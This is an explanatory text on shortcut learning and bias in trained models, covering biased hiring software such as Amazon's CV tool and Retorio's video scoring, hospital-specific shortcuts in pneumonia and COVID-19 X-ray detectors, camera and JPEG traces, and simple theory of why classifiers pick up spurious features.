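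### Equal numbers, unequal labels

Suppose an employer has recorded interviews with people from two groups, A and B, whose ability follows the same distribution on a scale from 0 to 100. Interviewers scored everyone in group A correctly but scored everyone in group B ten points too low. The employer trains a model to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the interviewers' scores. The best prediction for any candidate is then the average score interviewers gave to people with the same recorded characteristics. The table shows what an ideal model would predict for a candidate whose true ability is 70.

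| Training data | Candidate from A | Candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 from A and 200 from B, interviewers' scores | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000 from each, interviewers' scores | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000 from each, interviewers' scores, group undetectable | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 from each, accurate measure of later performance | 70 | 70 |

Balancing the numbers leaves the gap at ten points. An employer who invites everyone with a prediction of at least 65 will invite the candidate from A but not the equally able candidate from B.

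Hiding a candidate's group closes the gap between groups only if nothing else in the recording reveals the group, and faces, voices and clothes usually do. Vendors nevertheless advertise something like this. Drage and Mackereth (2022) criticise them for it in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, arguing that race and gender shape how observers read everything else about a candidate, so a company cannot strip them out of a system as if they were separate attributes.

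Changing the target removes the gap without hiding any information. It is a change to the data because it replaces the labels and leaves the network and the loss formula unchanged. The example therefore fits LeCun's claim that biased data make biased systems, but not his remedy of equal frequencies.

A better target is hard to find. If "performance" means a manager's rating, the manager may share the interviewers' prejudice. Performance figures also exist only for people the employer hired. With a cut-off of 65 on the interviewers' scores, members of group B needed a true ability of 75 to be hired, so those hired will perform better on average than their colleagues from group A. A model with imperfect data on ability could wrongly predict that applicants from group B are better in general.

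Employers can also keep the interviewers' scores and try to correct them. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring*, look for bias in the graders. Comparing graders could expose one who marks group B ten points lower than everyone else does, but it would miss the bias in the example above, where every interviewer makes the same mistake.

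### Amazon's CV tool

The best-known hiring case involved text, not images. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated applicants' CVs from one to five stars, according to Dastin (2018) in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report citing five people familiar with the project. The programs learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, and Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) notes that most of these came from men. By 2015 the team knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* explains that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges.

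Amazon changed the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but Dastin reports that they might still have found other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. A CV contains many weak clues to a person's sex, and deleting the ones somebody has noticed leaves the rest. Amazon says it abandoned the project before deploying it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Discrimination by AI in algorithmic hiring*.

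### The bookshelf test

A video contains many more clues for a model than a CV does. In 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published a test of software from Retorio, a Munich start-up. The software scored applicants on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers said it analysed voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions.

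The journalists produced several hundred clips, as Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains. In some, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and in the same style. For others, video producers recorded a diverse group of people and then altered the recordings. Each comparison changed only one factor. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes these results:

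| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf in the background | Asian test subject | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |

Changes to the audio had little effect. Bayerischer Rundfunk calls some of the differences between scores considerable. Kühne, a member of the broadcaster's staff, says in the presentation *Data Journalism & Algorithmic Accountability* that even small changes to the video setup could alter the profile significantly.

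The edited recordings are the best evidence. Only the background changes, while the face, words and gestures stay the same, so the background must have caused the change in the score. An audit of error rates is weaker evidence because it compares different people, who differ in many ways at once. The actress's recordings are slightly weaker evidence than the edited ones, because nobody gives exactly the same performance twice. To interpret her results, one would want to know how much the scores varied between takes in the same outfit.

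The headscarf result also shows why reliance on a feature should be considered separately from harm to a group. Employers generally prefer low neuroticism, so the headscarf helped on that trait. The software still should not have inferred personality from it, and a test with one actress can't show how the software would treat Muslim applicants in general. Darkening a video doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour either, because it also imitates a cheap camera or a badly lit room. Inverse says the darkening result hints at racial bias but adds that the effect could hurt anyone who can't record good video.

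The test does not show why a bookshelf changed the score, and the possible causes would need different fixes. The people who rated the training videos may have favored candidates with bookshelves, in which case the model learned their prejudice from the labels. Bookshelves may instead have happened to appear behind candidates who scored well for other reasons, a spurious correlation like the grass behind the cows. Or the network may have been unstable, so that almost any change to the picture moved the score.

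Retorio's reply supports the first explanation. According to Inverse, the company said its assessment considers such things just as an ordinary job interview does. This defence is coherent if the software's task is to predict what recruiters would think of a candidate, because recruiters do notice bookshelves, which makes a bookshelf a legitimate feature rather than a shortcut. But Retorio promised on a marketing page, *AI video interview*, that the product "reliably detects" an applicant's important personality traits, and a bookshelf pasted in afterwards carries no information about those.

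The company seems to have treated the two tasks as one. Retorio's *Template interal Employees*, a letter for clients to send to their own staff, says that the software lets an employer see applicants through the eyes of several thousand recruiters, and that this can eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism in recruiting. Using thousands of recruiters reduces the effect of any one person's whims. If each recruiter's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. But if all the recruiters deduct ten points from group B, the average for that group is still ten points too low.

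Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger gave a different answer in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. He said he did not know the details of the journalists' method, and that the company did not intend its software to decide who gets hired. "It's not an automatic filter," he said. A human reviewer might catch a strange score, but only if the reviewer has some reason to doubt it, and a low conscientiousness score doesn't show whether the candidate's glasses affected it.

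MIT Technology Review also tested two other products and found that a plausible score was poor evidence that the software had measured anything relevant. A journalist answered the interview questions by reading a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics aloud. Curious Thing, which interviews by phone, gave her 6 out of 9 for English, compared with 8.5 when she had answered in English. MyInterview transcribed the German as English nonsense and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the algorithm had inferred her personality from her voice, not her words. These failures involved sound, so they are not evidence about the companies' image analysis, but the software was predicting the same kind of target.

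### HireVue drops the face

HireVue, an American company, removed facial analysis from its hiring software, which had assigned traits to applicants based partly on their expressions. EPIC, an American privacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC (2021) reports that HireVue announced the change on 12 January 2021, about a year after the complaint.

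HireVue says it had already removed the visual component from all new assessments early in 2020. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reports the company's reason in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*: language analysis had improved so much that, in HireVue's internal research, "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments". EPIC reports that the company also acknowledged the public outcry.

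The stated reason concerns accuracy, not fairness. Once the model had the candidate's words, facial analysis improved its predictions very little. That could be true whether or not the analysis was biased, but it makes the decision easy, because a feature that adds almost nothing to accuracy isn't worth even a small risk of discrimination.

Removing the pictures removes every visual shortcut, including undiscovered ones, but it does not change the scores that the model learns to predict. If those scores were unfair to some group, the model can learn much of the same unfairness from language, as Amazon's programs did from CVs. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) noted that HireVue was still using intonation and behaviour.

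HireVue announced the removal of facial analysis together with an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined one assessment, for people at the start of their careers, as a representative case. Drage and Mackereth write that HireVue gave up its video analysis following the audit, but HireVue says it made the decision independently. If HireVue's account is correct, the audit is not evidence of whether the facial analysis was fair.

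### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Companies that develop these systems must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

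Requiring representative data mainly guards against sampling bias, and the balanced data in the worked example would easily meet that requirement. The article addresses the problem more directly where it requires providers to follow proper labelling procedures and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company that trains on interviewers' scores would have to state that it treats them as a measure of ability, so a regulator could at least challenge that assumption.

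These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for several kinds of system, including AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may ease one of Hooker's objections to fixing the data, that developers often lack the group labels they would need.

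Article 10 concerns only the data. Other articles require providers to test their systems, make them accurate and robust, and design them so that people can oversee them. A check like the Bavarian one, which swaps the background and compares the scores, fits better under the requirements for testing and robustness. Hohenberger's point that people make the final decision is about oversight, and would not excuse a provider from the rules on data.

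### Few systems and little access

These cases became public because employees talked to a reporter, journalists managed to try a product, or a company chose to make an announcement, so the systems involved may not be typical. Results can also differ widely between products that do the same job. In a separate investigation, Bayerischer Rundfunk tested four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Two of them gave a bare-chested male reporter a low score, then a very high one when he put on a black bra, even though it covered more of him. Testing only one service could have suggested that every service had the problem or that none did.

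Researchers have had little more access than journalists. Because the algorithms were largely proprietary, Drage and Mackereth studied what Retorio, MyInterview and HireVue wrote about bias on their websites and in their white papers. "There is little accountability for how these products are built or tested," Drage said in a University of Cambridge article about the work.

The companies' explanations are equally hard to check. HireVue's finding that faces added little came from internal research, and an outsider would need the interview recordings and outcome scores to repeat it. To find out why a bookshelf made someone look conscientious, a researcher would need Retorio's training videos and its recruiters' ratings. The researcher could then count how often bookshelves appeared behind highly rated candidates, replace the backgrounds, retrain the network and see whether the effect disappeared.

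## Tests on images from another hospital, camera or dataset

Researchers who train a network themselves can look for shortcuts without a company's help. They train it on pictures from one source, such as a hospital or a website, then test it on held-back pictures from that source (the internal test) and on pictures from somewhere else (the external test). If the network does well on the internal test but much worse on the external one, it probably relied on something peculiar to its training source. The internal test alone can't reveal this because the held-back pictures share the same peculiarity, just as held-back pictures of cows on grass could not expose the grass rule.

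Performance can drop on the external test for reasons other than a learned bias. The second source may contain harder cases, or its labels may follow a different rule. A model whose performance doesn't drop may still rely on a shortcut that works on both sources.

### Name That Dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 commonly used datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. It was right for 39% of new pictures, against 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from subject matter, since some datasets tended to show whole scenes and others single objects. But when they used only cropped pictures of cars, from five datasets, the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures also differed between datasets. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had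 a lot of racing cars.

They also trained car classifiers on six datasets and tested each one on all six. The classifiers' average precision, which is higher when pictures with cars are ranked above pictures without, averaged 53.4% on their own datasets and 27.5% on the others. These averages reflect how difficult each dataset is as well as bias. A person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on its own, because two of them were much easier. Comparing classifiers on the same test pictures is safer. On Caltech-101's cars, the classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9%, while those trained on other datasets averaged 39.4%.

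Datasets have since become far larger and more varied, but networks can still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six modern collections, the largest containing two billion pictures. With a million training pictures from each of three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. With all six collections, the network scored 69.2%, against 16.7% for guessing.

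As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorise which sample each training picture came from, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33%, the same as guessing. To identify the source of new pictures in the main experiment, which used different collections, the network must have found general differences between those collections.

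The choice of network made little difference. AlexNet, a design from 2012, scored 77.8%, and four later designs, including a transformer, scored between 82.4% and 84.7%. Even a network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. These results partly support LeCun's view that the choice of generic architecture matters little. All these networks can detect a dataset's signature when that is their task, but they might still differ in how much they rely on it for other tasks.

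The source of the pictures mattered more. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three collections, and accuracy at identifying which collection a picture came from exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which each draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Collections from the same source are apparently harder to tell apart, even when different teams filtered them.

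### What gives a dataset away

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what the signature consists of. They converted images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep only some of the information, and trained a new classifier on each form. Guessing among the three datasets would score 33.3%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
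|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0 |
| Pictures compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Map of which kind of object is where | 69.8 |
| A one-sentence written caption | 63.8 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour only | 48.5 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up to divide the signature into parts. But a written caption contains no trace of a camera or file format, so the collections must differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. Liu and He reached a similar conclusion by damaging the pictures. Heavy blurring, which should destroy most traces of file compression, reduced accuracy only from 84.7% to 78.1%.

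Zeng and Yin's team also trained an image generator on each collection, and a classifier could identify the source collection for 77.6% of the generated images. Generators therefore reproduce much of what distinguishes their training images. This result fits LeCun's explanation of why StyleGAN produced mostly white faces, but it does not show whether StyleGAN exaggerated the imbalance in its training data.

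These collections are large and varied, but they still differ in ways that hurt performance. Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of the six collections, and on each collection's held-back pictures, the network trained on that collection did best. A mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, gave the best average result. Mixing sources helps here because there are no labels for the source to predict. When there are labels and one source supplies most of the examples of a category, a network can use that source's signature as a shortcut for recognizing the category.

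### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Medical researchers often combine images from several hospitals, and hospitals differ in how sick their patients are. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

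| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within either hospital, the network trained on both was no better than the network trained on that hospital alone, yet it did far better on the two sets together, with an AUC of 0.931. This is because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH about 80% of the other X-rays. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without using any information from the lungs, gets an AUC of 0.861.

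Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but removing the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

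Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 pictures came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers realised only after looking through the pictures that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's pictures were stored with light and dark reversed.

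Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the model to rely on which hospital an image came from. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
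|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the researchers balanced the data so that the label was equally common at each hospital, the gap between the internal and external tests almost disappeared. The architecture and the number of patients stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the correlation between label and hospital created the gap and that changing the data can close it.

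Most of the gap closed because the internal score fell to a more realistic level. The gain in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. In the earlier comparison, the network trained on all the unbalanced data had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, though again with a wide margin of error. It may have learned more about pneumonia from the extra images while also learning to recognise the hospital. A model that uses a shortcut can therefore still be the best one available, but a hospital that buys it may wrongly expect it to score 0.931.

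### COVID-19 detectors that read markers and posture

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken their positive and negative examples from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the disease just as well. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors the same way, taking positive examples from 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative examples from the NIH. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

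DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had just as large a gap, so excessive complexity probably didn't cause it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in people whose lungs look normal, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease. They also trained on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative examples came from the same region, and tested on the first collection. Performance dropped again, so taking both categories from one region did not prevent the problem.

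To find out what the detectors were using, the researchers computed which pixels most affected the answer and then edited those parts of the picture. When they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds. As in the bookshelf test on Retorio's software, the rest of the picture stayed the same. Each figure comes from a single example, so the typical effect may be smaller.

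Posture may be a shortcut that works in many hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-Ray Images*, a 2020 study of COVID-19 detection, explains that staff usually X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, so the direction of the beam is a clue to how ill someone is, wherever the X-ray was taken. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise the direction, and the patient's sex, in X-rays from new hospitals, so a detector could use either clue and still pass an external test. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

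Few developers have tested their systems on external data. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, found that 7 of 23 studies of COVID-19 detection had tested on an independent dataset, including only 1 of the 11 that used chest X-rays. In 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* still described external testing at several sites as uncommon.

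A model's performance can drop even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 detector on X-rays from one institution. It scored an AUC of 0.76 there, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* (2025) notes that scanner software, working habits and the mix of patients all change over time, so a hospital's images can gradually become different from those used for training.

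### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Accuracy usually carries over from one hospital to another better than fairness does. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any disease. They measured fairness by the difference between two groups in how often a network missed a condition or, when detecting the absence of disease, wrongly declared a sick person healthy. Ordinary training produced large gaps, up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

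Several existing methods could close the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. Some give more weight to groups on which the network performs badly. Others train the network so that a second program cannot identify a patient's group from its internal features. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be most accurate elsewhere, but in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and group, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another 3, the relationship was only weakly positive.

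A network trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy lungs had almost the same error rate for men and women there. On X-rays from Boston, the same network's rate of wrongly declaring people healthy was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 higher for women. Its similar error rates at Stanford therefore did not mean that it had become fair in general.

The networks whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race tended to be fairest on images from elsewhere, and choosing them worked better than choosing the networks with the smallest gap between patient groups in Boston. This fits the idea that the networks were using those attributes as shortcuts, but it is a correlation across many networks, and Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode an attribute without using it. There is also less evidence on race, because only the Boston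 and Stanford collections recorded it.

### Traces of the camera and the file format

Some shortcuts are nearly invisible, unlike most of those so far, which people could see once they looked. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file discards fine detail in a pattern that depends on the settings, and lenses and sensors also leave traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that these traces affect which pictures a vision encoder treats as similar. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A well-known example is CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

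In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this happens because photographers and websites treat different subjects differently, so the traces predict the label. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

In ImageNet, the link between JPEG settings and category is weak. The researchers measured it with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-category version and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Networks trained on either version still encoded the JPEG settings well above chance, and those trained on the larger version did so more strongly. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that a stronger link leads to stronger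 encoding, since the larger version also has many more pictures and categories.

The researchers therefore controlled the link between JPEG settings and image category directly. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet category and recompressed all the pictures. Each picture received its category's combination with probability p and a random one otherwise. At p = 0 the link vanished, and a network trained on these pictures encoded JPEG settings at close to chance level, less strongly than a network trained on the original ImageNet. As p rose, the network encoded the settings more strongly and its answers depended on them more. Two sizes of transformer showed the same pattern as the convolutional network, and so did an experiment that resized the pictures instead of recompressing them.

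This experiment also shows how an ordinary held-out test misleads. When Stojnić and colleagues processed the test pictures the same way as the training pictures, the network looked more accurate as the link got stronger. On the original test pictures, strong links made it less accurate.

To test the effect of camera settings, the researchers selected three subsets of LAION with 6.4 million pictures each. The association between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396 in the first subset, 0.255 in the second, which was a random sample, and 0.166 in the third. The type of camera consistently interfered more with networks trained on the first subset than with those trained on the random sample, and it tended to interfere less with networks trained on the third. The evidence is a little weaker than in the JPEG experiment, because the three subsets contain different photographs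 and a simple test of how well the networks encoded camera settings gave less clear results.

Stojnić and colleagues then tried two remedies on a network trained on the original ImageNet. The first changed the data through extra augmentation during training, which randomly altered colours, blurred pictures and turned some grey. The second changed the model by adding a layer that transforms the trained network's output, while leaving the network itself unchanged. They trained this layer to prevent a second program from recovering the JPEG settings.

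In the table, distraction is the percentage-point change in accuracy between a test where the irrelevant trace points to the right answer and one where it points to wrong answers.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified, of 6 (%) | Camera maker identified, of 9 (%) | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera type | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
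| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

The two remedies worked about equally well alone and better together, and they lowered accuracy by less than two points. The added layer learned only about JPEG settings but also reduced the camera's influence on the network, though an earlier study had found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in an image's fine detail, so a network that stops using one kind of trace may stop using the others. This may not happen with shortcuts that have less in common.

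Without any remedy, the distraction had an effect of only about three points. This fits the results from dataset classification, where content mattered more than low-level traces. However, such traces are only weakly linked to the labels naturally found in ImageNet. In the early COVID-19 collections, an image's source predicted its label perfectly, so traces of the scanner or file format could be as useful to the network as signs of the disease.

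Augmentation also improved accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects, from 26.4% to 30.0%. This may be partly because the network relied less on camera traces, but training on grey and blurred pictures would help it recognise sketches even if that reliance hadn't changed.

### Attributes that nobody has noticed

Zech and colleagues could balance pneumonia rates across hospitals because they knew which hospital each image came from. They could not have balanced them across the two makes of scanner before noticing that there were two. Hooker raised this problem about resampling in general, and there is no obvious limit to the ways two collections might differ. Making the file format uniform is not enough. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks encoded traces of processing even when trained on artificial pictures saved with identical JPEG settings, perhaps because the generator's output resembled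 the photographs it was trained on.

Broad augmentation can reduce disparities between some groups without labels for those groups. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays that had been rotated, slanted, shrunk and warped, without giving the networks the patients' race, age or sex. Disparities in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, and the networks encoded less information about all three attributes. These reductions are useful, but most of the disparity remained.

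Whoever chooses the augmentation still has to guess what kind of clue the network might use. In the ImageNet experiments, blurring alone made networks much less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on their sensitivity to the camera. Similarly, blurring or recolouring an X-ray would not hide that the patient was lying in bed.

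## What theory says about which features a model learns

A cow has the same shape on grass and on sand, so a classifier could label every training picture correctly using only the animal. Many classifiers learn to use the grass anyway. To find out why, theorists study models simple enough to analyse exactly and train them on artificial data whose features they choose.

### A classifier with two features

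Suppose each training example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of two numbers. The first is the core feature, which the task is meant to measure, and it always equals y. The second is a shortcut, which equals 3y with probability p and −3y otherwise. An example is conflicting if its shortcut equals −3y. For cows and camels, the core feature would be the animal's shape and the shortcut would be the background, which takes up more of the picture.

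A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs +1 if this score is positive. The label times the score is the example's margin, which is positive when the output is correct. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−margin). It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. If some choice of weights gets every training example right, the weights learned by gradient descent eventually point in the same direction as those of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest w₁² + w₂² of any classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

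When p = 1, the only requirement is w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are (0.1, 0.3). A new conflicting example with label +1 has features (1, −3) and scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier gets it wrong. Including one conflicting example in the training set adds the requirement w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 and moves the solution to (1, 0), which gives the shortcut zero weight.

Gradient descent may take a long time to reach this solution. Starting from zero weights, the first step points along (1, 3(2p − 1)). With p = 0.95 that is (1, 2.7), so the classifier gets conflicting examples wrong. The table shows how long the error lasts if each step is 0.1 times the gradient.

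| Shortcut agrees with label | Direction of first step | Steps until conflicting examples come out right | Maximum-margin weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 3) | never | (0.1, 0.3) |
| 99% | (1, 2.94) | about 1,500 | (1, 0) |
| 95% | (1, 2.7) | about 230 | (1, 0) |
| 50% | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |

In the 95% row, the classifier scores 95% on held-back examples for about the first 230 steps. Engineers who stopped training then would ship a model that relies on the shortcut, even though training longer with the same data and architecture would have produced a perfect one.

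Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the cause of this delay a statistical skew. At the start of training, every example has the same loss, so the majority determines the direction of the updates. By the time the conflicting examples dominate the loss, the gradients have shrunk, so training undoes the early steps slowly. They prove that in tasks like this one, the shortcut's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when p is higher. The value of 1/ln t halves between 1,000 steps and a million.

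They also tested the effect of proportions alone. They started with pictures in which an added shortcut agreed with the label exactly half the time, then copied the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The copies added no new information and left the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the shortcut. This happened with both a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on small photographs. This is good evidence that proportions matter even when the architecture and the set of distinct pictures stay the same.

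### Predictive features and available ones

The shortcut's size matters as well as its reliability. If it shrinks from 3 to 1/3 while p stays at 1, the maximum-margin weights become (0.9, 0.3), and a conflicting example scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is classified correctly. The correlation is as strong as before, and only the units have changed. Preprocessing can have a similar effect on pictures, for example by cropping them so that the animal fills more of the frame, and so can an architecture that amplifies some patterns more than others.

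Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. Because some reliance on a correlated feature can be statistically sensible, they compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the network's extra reliance on the shortcut as bias.

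When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it to the core feature even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut than shallow ones when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. Architecture made a difference while the data stayed fixed, as it did in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues. But these were small fully connected networks trained on artificial numbers, so the result is weak evidence for choosing between two modern vision architectures.

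Unlike the example above, the linear models in these experiments showed little bias, because both of Hermann and colleagues' features are noisy. No linear classifier can then classify every example correctly, and a single one is best, so tripling the size of a feature just divides its weight by three. In the example with p = 1, many classifiers are perfect, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns.

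Hermann and colleagues also prove that networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof applies to an approximation of very wide two-layer networks. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias but not whether it is large enough to matter.

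The experiments with images are more informative about the effect of a feature's size. In one, the core feature was the colour of a square and the shortcut was the colour of a circle. A ResNet relied on the circle when it covered more pixels than the square, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. In another, the network classified birds photographed against land or water. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the less usual background for their class. None of these changes altered how often the background agreed with the label, so a data intervention can weaken a shortcut without rebalancing the dataset.

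### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature example, a straight line can separate the classes using either feature, but recognising a cow takes a more complicated rule than recognising green. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones would work better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a rule is by counting the straight pieces its decision boundary needs. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

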